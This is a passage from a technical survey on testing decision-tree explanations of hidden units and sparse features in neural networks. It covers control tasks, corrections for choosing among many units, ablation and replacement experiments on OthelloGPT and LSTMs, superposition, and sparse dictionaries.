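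These derive from the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced for classifiers in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probe to predict it. Knowledge of language can't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the network's score is much weaker evidence about the vectors, because the network could learn almost anything from them. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's real and random scores its selectivity.

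Their recipe soon drew criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task quite unlike natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring description length instead of accuracy. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

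A control task for the tree probe would be to predict an artificial unit that has a random activation for each character. Suppose there are 100 equally common characters with evenly spread values. A tree that can split on sets of characters can sort them by value and halve the list three times, which gives eight leaves and an R² of about 0.98, even though its rules are meaningless collections of characters. If each character has a separate yes-or-no feature instead, a tree with eight leaves has seven splits that can isolate only seven characters, and R² is about 0.20. By this measure, trees that split on character sets are very unselective, and a high R² from one of them is weak evidence unless the sets make sense.

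### Choosing among many units

The "dead salmons" in the 2025 paper's title refer to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis used thousands of measurements without correcting for their number, so some were bound to look like responses by chance.

Fitting a tree to every unit and reporting the best one carries the same risk. Suppose a network has 1,000 units, each with a tree whose true R² is 0.50, and measuring R² on the held-out documents has a standard error of 0.05. The best of the thousand will score about 0.66. The held-out documents no longer give an unbiased score for that unit, because the researcher used them to choose it. On a third set of documents, kept aside until after the choice, its tree would score about 0.50. If somebody edits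 the rules or picks between several trees for the unit, they also have to do that before using the third set.

Significance tests need a similar adjustment. Testing 1,000 units separately with the usual Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.00005 or less for each unit, and therefore at least 19,999 random networks. Twenty are enough if the trained network's best unit is compared with the best unit of each random network. This comparison is fair because every random network has the same chance to produce a unit that fits well by luck. Showing a few randomly chosen trees next to the best one also lets readers see what a typical unit looks like.

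### What to report about a unit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state how well an explanation fits, how uncertain it is, which null comparisons it has passed and how far the claim extends. For a tree fitted to one hidden unit, a report should give:

- the text, the feature set, the tree's settings and its number of leaves
- R² on untouched documents, or F1 together with the share of steps at which the unit is on
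- how often the main splits recur on resampled documents, with correlated features grouped
- the scores of trees fitted to random networks and to shuffled activations
- how many units the researcher examined and how they chose this one
- what the unit did on inputs constructed to separate the rule from its likeliest rival
- any splits left out of the printed tree, and the score of the rule as printed

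## Testing a tree's rules by changing the network

A tree can perfectly predict a hidden unit that the network doesn't use. Suppose a unit is 1 inside comments and 0 outside, but all its outgoing weights, both to the output scores and to the next hidden state, are zero. A tree with the right features would reach an R² of 1, but deleting the unit would not change any of the network's predictions. The tree explains only what sets the unit's activation, which Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish from explaining how the activation affects the network's output.

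The gap between predicting when a neuron is active and knowing what the model uses it for can be large. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested short descriptions that GPT-4 had written of neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. Three hundred of the most highly rated descriptions predicted when their neurons were active with an average F1 of 0.56. To test whether the model uses such neurons, the researchers gave it prompts like "The capital of Canada is". They took neurons described as responding to places, gave them the values from a prompt about another country, and checked whether the answer changed to that country's capital. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words worked far better,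 but still required changing hundreds of neurons.

One way to test a tree's rule is to ablate the unit and look for the particular failure that the rule predicts. The other is to replace the unit's activations with the tree's predictions and see whether the network still works.

### Predicting the damage

Removing almost any part of a network can make it somewhat worse, so an overall drop in accuracy is weak evidence for a rule. If the network uses a unit to keep track of comments, ablating that unit should raise the loss inside comments and leave it about the same elsewhere.

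Lakretz and colleagues ran this kind of test, without trees, on an LSTM that predicts the next word. They fixed each of its 1,300 hidden units at zero in turn and checked whether the network still preferred the right verb form to the wrong one. The two units that store the subject's number stood out. These are the percentages of correct verbs, where a dash means a fall of less than 10%:

| Sentence type | Intact network | Unit 776 at zero | Unit 988 at zero |
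|---|---|---|---|
| "The boys near the car greet" | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| "The boy near the cars greets" | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| "The boy greets" | 100 | – | – |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The network therefore relies on unit 776 for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones, most heavily when a noun of the opposite number comes between subject and verb. In sentences like "The boy openly and deliberately greets", which have no such noun, ablating the matching unit still lowered accuracy from about 99% to about 80%. Accuracy on short sentences holds up because ten other units track the number of the most recent noun. Ablating those ten lowered accuracy on the short sentences more than ablating random sets of the same size. On sentences from Wikipedia, ablating unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating unit 988 had no similar effect, so testing only on ordinary text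 could have missed unit 988's role.

A fair test needs controls. One control is to compare the unit with all the others, as *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* does for an Italian LSTM. It counts an ablation as significant if the network's accuracy is more than three standard deviations below the average over all 1,300 single-unit ablations. Another control is to check behaviour that the rule does not cover. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, selected the attention heads and blocks of neurons that matter most for particular tasks in language models. For most tasks, ablating these parts hurt more than ablating the same number of random parts of the same type. But with one selection method, ablating a task's own parts lowered its accuracy only 0.7 points more than ablating the parts selected for other tasks. Sets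 of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

The result also depends on the value that replaces the activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes several options, including zero, the average, and the value from another randomly chosen input. For a comment unit that is on for 40% of the text, zero means "outside a comment", so setting the unit to zero should do harm only inside comments. The average, 0.4, is a value the unit never normally has, so using it may do harm everywhere. A value from a random position will be wrong 60% of the time inside comments and 40% of the time outside.

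### Othello and a network that learned to play it

The fullest test of trees by intervention uses OthelloGPT, a transformer that reads the list of moves in a game of Othello and predicts the next legal move. Unlike a recurrent network, it doesn't carry a hidden state from one move to the next. At each move, it passes information up through eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, and can use what the layers below computed for earlier moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced this kind of network. The version that Singh and colleagues studied has 25 million parameters, was trained on games of random legal moves, and predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy.

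In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if the square is empty and a straight line from it, along a row, column or diagonal, crosses one or more of the opponent's discs and then reaches one of the player's own. The discs in between change colour. The shortest pattern that makes a move legal involves three squares. For example, C0 is a legal move if C0 is empty AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine. This rule has the same form as a path through a decision tree.

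The network receives only the moves, not the board. But earlier researchers found that simple linear classifiers could tell from the network's activations whether each square is mine, theirs or empty, with over 99% accuracy from the end of layer 4 onwards. Singh and colleagues also removed the directions that such classifiers use at the end of layer 5 and trained new classifiers. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three options, so there was no second linear copy of the board. These results make the state of each square a sensible feature for a tree.

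Jennifer Lin and three co-authors, two of whom later worked with Singh, had analysed the network by hand in 2024. They found that if the last move was on A4, and B4 and C4 were occupied, one neuron in layer 1 pushed the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. They also found 610 neurons that each detected patterns making one particular move legal, with an F1 above 0.99.

Their ablations show that knowing when a neuron is active is not enough to predict its effect on the network's output. Ablating the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. Ablating those in layer 7 raised the matching move's probability by 15%. The layer 7 neurons also become active when a move is legal, but they lower its probability. Lin and her co-authors suggest that this helps the network give all legal moves the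 same probability, as its training on random moves requires. A tree fitted to one of these neurons could have an excellent F1 and still lead a reader to expect that the neuron raises the move's probability.

### Fitting trees to the neurons

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. They fitted a tree of depth 4 to each neuron, using 6,000 games and the 320 board features described earlier. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had a tree with an R² above 0.7. Neurons in layers 5 and 6 were the easiest to describe with rules. Earlier layers seem mainly to compute the state of the board.

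The trees scored higher than two simpler methods, lasso and RIPPER. Lasso is a linear regression that penalises large weights, so only a few features keep nonzero weights. It can't express AND. Suppose a neuron is 1 when three independent conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and each condition holds half the time. The best linear formula gives each condition a weight of 0.25 and has an R² of only 0.43, while a tree with three splits predicts the neuron perfectly. RIPPER learns if-then rules directly and predicts only whether a neuron is on or off. It can express AND, so its lower F1 scores are more informative than lasso's lower scores.

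A tree could still fit a neuron well by using features that merely occur together with those the neuron responds to. To check for this, Singh and colleagues compared each neuron's input weights with the directions in which the network represents features of the board, and listed the features that stood out by more than two standard deviations. The trees' most important features matched these lists better than Lasso's or RIPPER's did. Because this check uses the network's own weights, it gives some protection against the mistake about indentation and position in the line, which no score on similar text could reveal.

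### Putting the trees into the network

In the replacement test, Singh and colleagues took the neurons whose trees had an R² above 0.7 and replaced their activations with the trees' predictions, in several layers at a time but not in layer 7. The network's accuracy on legal moves stayed high. The KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ, stayed low. Removing the same neurons or fixing them at their average activations sharply reduced performance.

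If the network worked equally well with these neurons fixed at their averages, it wouldn't need their activations to vary, and success with the trees would be no evidence for the rules. Since it works less well that way, the trees evidently capture most of the variation that matters to the network, even where they miss up to 30% of the variance.

The test covers only part of each layer, though. In layer 5, the other 1,135 neurons kept their real activations and could have made up for some of the trees' errors. The substituted values also came from complete regression trees, so the test doesn't show that the simplified rules would work as well.

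Accuracy on legal moves is also a lenient measure. If there are ten legal moves, a prediction counts as correct if those moves have the ten highest scores. In one of Singh and colleagues' ablation examples, the score for a legal move to D1 fell from 8.56 to 4.05, which cut its probability to about 1% of what it was, relative to moves whose scores did not change. The prediction still counted as correct because the illegal moves scored only 2.19. The low KL divergence is therefore better evidence than the high accuracy.

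### Removing the neurons for one pattern

The second experiment tested individual rules. For each of the 60 squares where a player can move, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns of three squares that make the move legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. The two patterns were equally far from the centre of the board. One, chosen at random, was the target, and the other was the control. The researchers then searched the trees for neurons whose rules the target pattern satisfied.

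The test used two groups of positions from 500 games held out from fitting. The first group had the target pattern but not the control pattern, and the second had the reverse. The same neurons were set to zero in both groups. If the rules are right, the move should become much less probable in the first group and stay about as probable in the second.

| Effect on the move | Outer 48 squares: target | Outer 48 squares: control | All 60 squares: target | All 60 squares: control |
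|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% of original | 7.7% | 0.76% | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Probability below 5% of original | 23.9% | 4.0% | 19.1% | 6.2% |
| Probability below 10% of original | 34.4% | 7.9% | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.057 | 0.031 |

The effect is specific, since the same ablation does more damage on every measure when the target pattern makes the move legal. The size of the difference depends on the measure. On the outer squares, the move's probability falls below 1% ten times as often for the target as for the control, but the average fall is only twice as large. Singh and colleagues left out the 12 squares next to the centre after finding poor results there, which they attribute to neurons those squares share. The figures for all 60 squares are therefore the fairer summary.

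Some of the damage in the control positions could occur even if the trees are correct. A neuron's rule is an OR of several paths, and the search returns the neuron if any path fits the target pattern. If another path fits the control pattern, ablating the neuron should affect both the target and control positions.

### Why most moves survive

The effect is also far from complete. Even on the outer squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the target positions. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting these moves, which their trees miss.

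One reason is the depth limit. A line that crosses k of the opponent's discs requires k + 2 conditions: an empty square, k discs that are theirs and one that is mine. A tree of depth 4 can test all of them only if k is 1 or 2. Singh and colleagues give five-condition rules as an example of what their trees may miss. Two short patterns together can also exceed the limit. Suppose a neuron detects moves to C0 either through D1 and E2 or through C1 and C2. After testing C0, D1 and E2, the tree can test only one more condition, but checking the other line takes two.

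They also mention neurons that depend on continuous quantities and computations spread over groups of neurons. Jim Maar's 2025 analysis gives some evidence that such mechanisms matter. He found that the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, compute something like a weighted average of each disc's past colours, with recent moves and flips counting more. No short list of yes-or-no conditions describes such an average well.

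Maar also tested whether neurons compute which discs to flip using simple rules, such as "two of my discs lie in this direction before one of yours". He matched neurons to rules by their average activations. For each move, he then left unchanged only the neurons whose rules applied and fixed all the others in the layer at their average activations. In most layers, the network identified flipped discs no better than when he fixed every neuron. It did better only in later layers, where many neurons had matching rules and so were not fixed.

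Maar regards this as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons follow readable rules. That assessment seems right, because he tried only one narrow family of rules and didn't rule out a programming error. His test was also stricter than the one Singh and colleagues used. They removed a few neurons and kept the rest to see whether the removed neurons contributed, while Maar tested whether the chosen neurons were enough by themselves. Both results can hold if the network combines rule-like neurons with much else.

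Language models show a similar pattern. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) groups neurons by simple arithmetic heuristics and ablates one group at a time. It reports that accuracy, initially 95%, drops by an average of 29% on problems where the ablated group's heuristic applies, and by less on other problems. It concludes that each heuristic adds only a little to the right answer's score and that the model succeeds by combining many.

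Ablation can also understate what a neuron does. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after one attention layer in a language model was removed, another layer's effect increased and partly made up for the loss. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that some later neurons already oppose a component's signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. If a neuron adds 4 to a move's score and a later one subtracts 2 in response, ablating the first lowers the score by only 2. In four language models, 68 of the 81 later components they tested responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. The neurons in OthelloGPT's layer 7 that lower the scores of legal moves could have this effect, though nobody seems to have tested it.

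### Ablating a unit with a memory

These tests need some changes for a recurrent network. In OthelloGPT, a neuron in layer 5 can affect later moves only through the layers above it. In an LSTM, a hidden unit affects every unit's gates and new content at the next step, including its own. If we ablate it throughout a document, a failure at step 500 may come from the missing unit or from drift in other units' activations over the previous 499 steps.

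In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) slightly adjusted an LSTM's hidden and cell states at a single step, just after the subject of a sentence, so that a classifier could read the subject's number more accurately. They then let the network continue normally. The adjustment still affected the states several words later, sometimes more strongly than at first, and it also affected the gates, which they had not changed directly. The network chose the correct verb form 85.4% of the time, up from 78.1%.

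It also matters which part of the unit we ablate. The LSTM computes the hidden unit h_t from the memory cell c_t, so changing h_t at one step leaves the stored value in place. For a unit that stays on throughout a comment, the main options are:

| Intervention | What the network loses |
|---|---|
| Set h_t to zero at one step | The unit's signal at that step, which normally returns at the next |
| Set c_t to zero at one step | The stored value, until the network writes it again |
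| Set h_t to zero at every step | The whole unit, because c_t reaches other units only through h_t |
| Set the previous c to zero at every step | The cell's memory, but not the unit's response to the current character |
| Cut the weights from h_t to the output scores | The unit's direct effect on predictions, but not its effect on other units |

*ApproxBrain* (2026), a paper on simulated nervous systems, warns that fixing a state, blocking its outgoing connections and deleting it have different consequences. A report on an LSTM unit should therefore specify exactly what the researcher changed and at which time steps.

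Erasing only the memory is especially useful. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this in a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They set the previous values of chosen parts of the hidden state to zero and let the network recompute those parts from the current input. Doing this to 59 parts that seemed to store planned moves reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 parts. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 planning parts reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference in number explains only some of the gap.

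The same test could settle what Krakovna's comment units do. Erasing a unit's memory should make little difference if the unit only responds briefly to comment marks, but should raise the loss after the opening mark if the unit stays on for the whole comment. Erasing the memory cell just once, ten characters into a 40-character comment, should make the network do worse on the remaining 30 characters, unless other units restore the value. The network should recover after the comment ends. Erasing the cell ten characters into ordinary code should change almost nothing, because the unit is already at zero there.

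In replacement, the tree's prediction replaces h_t at every step, so a tree that uses the unit's previous activation must use its own last prediction instead. Small errors can build up. If the network is stable in Miller and Hardt's sense, with contraction factor λ, and the tree adds an error of at most δ at each step, the total difference stays below δ/(1 − λ), which is 10δ if λ is 0.9. A network that holds information indefinitely has no such limit.

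The network's loss with the tree should fall between its normal loss and its loss with the unit fixed at its average:

```
share recovered = (L_average − L_tree) / (L_average − L_normal)
```

If the three losses are 1.40, 1.32 and 1.30, the tree recovers 80% of what the unit contributes. If fixing the unit at its average hardly raises the loss, the denominator is close to zero and the test can't show much about the tree.

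With only ten units, one could even replace all of them with trees at once. If the trees use only the last ten characters, the altered LSTM can't use anything earlier, so the loss would rise both from the trees' errors and from the missing older text. Giving the trees a longer window or state features would help separate the two effects.

One could also repeat the Othello experiment on a recurrent network. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs on the game, whose top prediction was legal about 90% of the time. The board features and patterns would need no changes. The researcher would ablate the selected hidden units only at the move under test, so that earlier moves are unaffected, and would use only positions where the intact network correctly predicts that the move is legal.

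## When one unit is not the right thing to explain

Trees of depth 4 gave good descriptions of fewer than half of the neurons in layer 5 of OthelloGPT. Deeper trees or better features might help with some of the others. But a unit can also be hard to describe briefly because the network uses a distributed representation, which *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) describes as common in language models. Each unit then represents parts of several properties, so even a correct tree for it is hard to read.

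### Two properties on the diagonals

An invented network with two units keeps track of whether the text is inside a quotation and whether the line is indented. Instead of giving each property its own unit, it uses the two diagonals:

```
unit 1 = 0.5 × quotation + 0.5 × indented
unit 2 = 0.5 × quotation − 0.5 × indented
```

Suppose two properties, being inside a quotation and being in indented text, each count as 1 when they hold and 0 when they don't. One unit's activation is half the sum of the two values, and a second unit's is half the quotation value minus half the indentation value. If each property holds half the time, independently of the other, a single split explains only half of either unit's variance. A perfect tree for either unit takes three splits and tests both properties, so neither unit appears to represent a single property. But the sum of the two activations is exactly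 1 inside quotations and 0 elsewhere, so a tree fitted to the sum needs only one split. The first activation minus the second is likewise 1 in indented text and 0 elsewhere.

The trees get much worse as the number of properties grows. If a unit is the sum of ten such properties with equal weights, a perfect tree needs 1,023 splits, and a tree of depth 4 has an R² of only 0.40. A linear formula with ten weights would predict the same unit perfectly, so a linear fit is worth trying when a tree does badly.

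The tree method can also explain a combination of units, because the activation column can hold any number computed from the hidden state, such as the sum above. The difficulty is knowing which combination to use.

### A running count in the whole hidden state

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where one combination of units explains most of what the network does. The researchers trained four types of recurrent network, including LSTMs, to classify reviews as positive or negative, using three datasets. The units of an LSTM looked impossible to interpret when plotted one by one.

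The hidden state as a whole was much simpler. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of its variance over 1,000 test reviews, while the states of an untrained network spread over many more directions. Positive words such as "great" moved the hidden state one way, negative words such as "bad" the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it.

The researchers then searched for fixed points, which are hidden states that barely change when the input is zero. If F is the network's update and N the number of units, these are the states that make the following quantity almost zero:

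```
q = (1/N) × ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²
```

About 500 approximate fixed points lay along a nearly one-dimensional curve that lined up with the weights the network uses to read out its answer. This curve is an approximate line attractor. Without informative words, the hidden state settles near the line and stays about where it is, and an informative word moves it along the line.

To measure how long it stays, they approximated the network near each fixed point by a linear one. A linear network's movements separate into modes, each shrinking by a constant factor λ per word, with a time constant of 1/|ln|λ|| words. For the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average review has about 175 words. So the network mostly keeps a running count of positive words minus negative ones.

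If the hidden state lay exactly on a straight line, every unit would be a scaled copy of this count. Trees with the count as a feature would then all learn the same step function, up to scale, and fitting one to each unit would repeat a single finding hundreds of times. It would be better to fit one tree to the position along the line. Trees given only the last ten words would do badly, because at the hundredth word those ten account for only a tenth of the count's variance if the words are independent.

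Real hidden states lie only near the line. The 90% figure also refers to total variance, which the most variable units can dominate, so some units may depend mainly on something other than position along the line. That could be why single units looked complicated even though the network's overall mechanism was simple.

The count is also an incomplete explanation, because it ignores word order and so can't handle "not bad". On Yelp reviews, the LSTM was right 95.1% of the time and a model that only weighs individual words was right 93.4% of the time, so the LSTM may have learned something about order. On IMDB film reviews, however, the simpler model did better. The linear approximation was off by about 10% at each step, and these errors added up, so it classified reviews much less accurately than the real network.

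Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that line attractors may arise in other tasks that involve gathering evidence over a long sequence. But a sentiment classifier gives only one yes-or-no answer, so it needs to keep little more than one running total. A network that predicts the next character has to track quotations, brackets and indentation at the same time, so there is less reason to expect its hidden state to stay near a single line.

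### Sparse features as targets

A hidden state with N units has only N perpendicular directions, but a network may represent more than N properties. For example, two units can represent three properties as directions 120 degrees apart. When only one property holds, the hidden state has a component of 1 along that property's direction and −0.5 along each of the other two, so a threshold at zero identifies the right one. Researchers call this superposition. It works best when few properties hold at once. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) gives superposition as the reason single neurons rarely match clean concepts.

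A sparse dictionary tries to undo the packing by learning many directions, each with its own threshold. The trees can then predict these sparse features instead of units. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a master's thesis at UCLA, does this for a six-layer transformer that plays Othello on a 6 × 6 board. The transformer learned from about 5.7 million games of random legal moves, and 99.62% of its top predictions are legal. Its dictionaries have 8,192 features per layer and compute

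```
z      = W_enc x + b_enc
a_i    = z_i if z_i > θ_i, otherwise 0
output = W_dec a + b_dec
```

Here x is a vector of 128 numbers from inside the transformer, and a_i is the activation of sparse feature i. Zhang trained two kinds of dictionary. An autoencoder reproduces the vector that one layer passes to the next, while a transcoder reproduces the output of a layer's block of neurons from the block's input. Training leaves the transformer fixed and penalises both worse predictions and the number of active features. On average, 10 to 45 features are active at each move in the first five layers, and more than 200 in the last layer. With any one dictionary in place, the transformer's accuracy stayed within 0.33 percentage points of the original.

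For each sparse feature, Zhang fitted trees that predict whether it is on from about 700 yes-or-no properties of the game. These include who occupies each square, which discs the last move flipped, the previous six moves and how many discs are on the board. Zhang tried depths up to 10 and kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99, or the best one if none got that far. These are the shares of features whose trees passed two cut-offs:

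| Layer | Transcoder, F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 above 0.90 | Autoencoder, F1 above 0.99 | Autoencoder, F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

Near-perfect trees become rare in later layers. In layer 0, typical rules are "the current move is 18" or "nobody has played on square 19 yet". One feature in layer 1 detects endgames with at least 28 discs on the board and fewer than three legal moves. Trees that pass the lower cut-off do not become steadily rarer, but Zhang notes that most of those in layer 5 are too deep and complicated for a person to understand.

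The comparison at layer 0 depends on which features are counted. Zhang fitted trees only to features with at least three "on" and three "off" examples, which excluded 285 of the 543 transcoder features that were ever active there. Near-perfect features make up 28% of all 543. The same calculation gives 35% for the autoencoder, which then has the higher share.

Zhang also removed the least active transcoder features until accuracy was about to fall below 99.5%, or below the layer's normal accuracy if that was lower. In layer 0, 150 of the 291 remaining features had an F1 above 0.99, compared with 2 of 800 in layer 5. The trees are therefore least exact for the features closest to the transformer's final answer.

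Six interventions tested whether the transformer uses the features. In one, Zhang swapped the activations of "the current move is 32" and "the current move is 18" in layer 0. This lowered the probability of the moves legal only after 32 from 12.7% to 0.2%, and raised the probability of the move legal only after 18 from 0.05% to 14.1%. Another intervention set nine layer 4 features about one square to zero. A move that would be legal only if the opponent's disc on that square were gone then rose in probability from 0.02% to 7.4%. Doing the same in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. These changes are large and specific, but all six interventions use positions from a single game.

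### What an F1 of 0.99 means here

Zhang fitted the trees to equal numbers of "on" and "off" examples and reports no scores at natural proportions. As in the earlier example with rare units, this can make a rule look much better than it is. In layer 0, an average of 13.6 out of 543 transcoder features are active at a time, so a typical feature is on at about 2.5% of moves. If a rule for such a feature has a balanced F1 of 0.99 and all its errors are false alarms, its F1 at natural proportions is 0.72. Under the same assumption, a balanced F1 of 0.90 could fall to 0.19. If all the errors are misses, F1 is the same at natural proportions, but Zhang doesn't say which kind of error the trees make.

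Two smaller problems also bias the results in favour of the trees. Zhang chose each tree's depth on the same validation data used to calculate its F1. Some samples are tiny, and a perfect score on 30 positive examples can't rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent.

A comparison with an untrained transformer is also missing. This matters most in layer 0, where many of the near-perfect features depend on whether a single move has occurred. Heap and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on random transformers also tend to produce features tied to one or a few tokens.

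### Did mixed neurons limit the earlier trees?

Zhang argues that superposition limited Singh and colleagues to an R² of about 0.8, and that the F1 scores above 0.99 show this ceiling to be largely an artefact of neurons with mixed meanings. Singh and colleagues report no such ceiling. They count neurons at cut-offs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The two studies also differ in almost everything that affects a tree's score:

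| | Singh and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 8 × 8 | 6 × 6 |
| What the tree predicts | a neuron's activation | whether a sparse feature is on |
| Score | R² | F1 on balanced data |
| Properties offered to the tree | 320 | about 700 |
| Maximum depth | 4 | 10 |

The difference in scores could produce the gap by itself. For example, a feature might be on at 2.5% of moves, and its activations at those moves might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A tree that perfectly predicts whether the feature is on has an F1 of 1. If the tree predicts the average activation for "on" moves and for "off" moves, its R² is only 0.80, because it misses the variation among the "on" moves. Zhang's features do vary this way. One with an F1 of 1.000 ranges from 5.6 to 10.4 while it is on.

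Some ordinary neurons also reach the higher standard without a dictionary, such as the 610 pattern detectors that Jennifer Lin and her co-authors found in the 8 × 8 network. Mixed neurons may still partly explain why many trees fit poorly. Fitting Zhang's trees to the 6 × 6 transformer's own neurons, with the same properties, depths and score, would show how much a dictionary helps. The thesis doesn't include this test, though it would take little compute because the transformer has only 512 neurons per layer.

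### What the random forests add

To check whether a poorly fitting tree was too simple or lacked the right properties, Zhang also fitted a random forest to each sparse feature, combining 100 trees of depth up to 10. The table shows which of the two models had an F1 above 0.90:

| F1 above 0.90 | Transcoder features | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Forest only | 13.3% | 7.7% |
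| Neither | 13.1% | 20.0% |

For the remaining 2–3%, only the single tree passed, typically because the forest overfitted a few examples. Forests seldom succeed where a single tree fails, so Zhang concludes that the main obstacle is the list of properties and that better properties would help more than stronger models.

The first row is hard to reconcile with the earlier results by layer. A feature can be in that row only if its single tree has an F1 above 0.90, yet just 49.8% of the autoencoder's trees exceed 0.90 in the earlier results. For transcoders the figures are closer, at 70.9% and 66.7%. Perhaps Zhang drew new samples for the comparison. The mismatch affects the conclusion that autoencoder features are cleaner than transcoder features in layers 0 to 4. For those layers, the forest comparison puts 85.4% of autoencoder features and 68.5% of transcoder features in the first row, but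 in the earlier results the transcoder figure is higher, at 62.4% against 59.3%.

A forest can also fail when no properties are missing. Forests grow their trees greedily, so they can overlook properties that matter only in combination, and they need enough examples. A sparse feature could also be a sum of many weak influences that no set of yes-or-no tests captures well. Zhang's example of a feature with missing properties has an F1 of 0.818 with a tree and 0.863 with a forest, which shows only that more trees didn't help much. If adding a property raised the score, that would be direct evidence that the property had been missing. Zhang suspects that most of the poorly described features in layer 4 compute the directions and positions of flips, but the list of properties already includes which discs the last move flipped and in which directions. A missing property would have to be something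 else, perhaps which discs a possible next move would flip.

### Rules for networks that read tables

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) combines sparse features and rules in feed-forward networks for tables, such as census records. An autoencoder turns the last hidden layer into sparse features, and the prediction is a weighted sum of them. For each feature, the program Skope-rules looks for a short rule that picks out the rows that activate it most strongly. On the census data, the network predicts income about as well as an ordinary one, with an F1 of 0.795 against 0.796.

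The rules are easy to read, with an average of about two conditions, but they miss many relevant rows. Elhadri and colleagues required a precision of 1.0, so a rule should select only rows that strongly activate the feature. The rules they list for the census data cover between 24% and 82% of those rows. The rule with the lowest coverage selects women aged 18 or under who work at most 24 hours a week, and it covers 236 of the 978 rows that strongly activate its feature. Even with perfect precision, a recall of 0.24 gives an F1 of 0.39. For some features the program finds no rule.

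These rules give conditions under which a feature is strongly active but describe little of its behavior otherwise. The paper's description of the whole network as "fully interpretable" is therefore too generous. A tree fitted to the same feature would have to make a prediction for every row, so its score would include the cases that the rules leave out.

### Units in newer recurrent models

Recurrent networks have returned in language modelling with designs such as Mamba, RWKV and Gated DeltaNet. In many of them the memory is a matrix, which makes a single coordinate an even less natural thing to explain. Gated DeltaNet updates its memory S with

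```
S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t-1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ
```

where the network computes the vectors k_t and v_t and the numbers α_t and β_t from the input. The last term adds the product of one entry of k_t and one entry of v_t to each cell of the matrix, so a single token can change all 16,384 cells of a 128 × 128 memory. The formula contains no squashing function. One could rotate k_t, the memory and the vectors that read it together without changing the result, so any special role for single cells has to come from other parts of the network.

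In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) therefore trains a dictionary whose entries are matrices with the same form as these updates. To test an entry, Young compares replacing the model's own update with the entry against deleting the update, and checks which leaves the final predictions closer to the original. Replacement did better at 92.4% of 4,851 positions in a Gated DeltaNet model, and at 88.1% in a version of Mamba-2. In one layer of a larger model, replacement did no better than chance. Some entries have recognisable triggers, such as punctuation next to the numbers in a list.

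When Young retrained the dictionary from a different random start, less than 1% of the specific entries reappeared. A tree fitted to a sparse feature may therefore describe something that the next dictionary doesn't contain, but a hidden unit is the same for everyone who studies the network. Even so, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) uses sparse features to compare a small Mamba model with a transformer, because the mixed meanings of individual neurons would confound a direct comparison.

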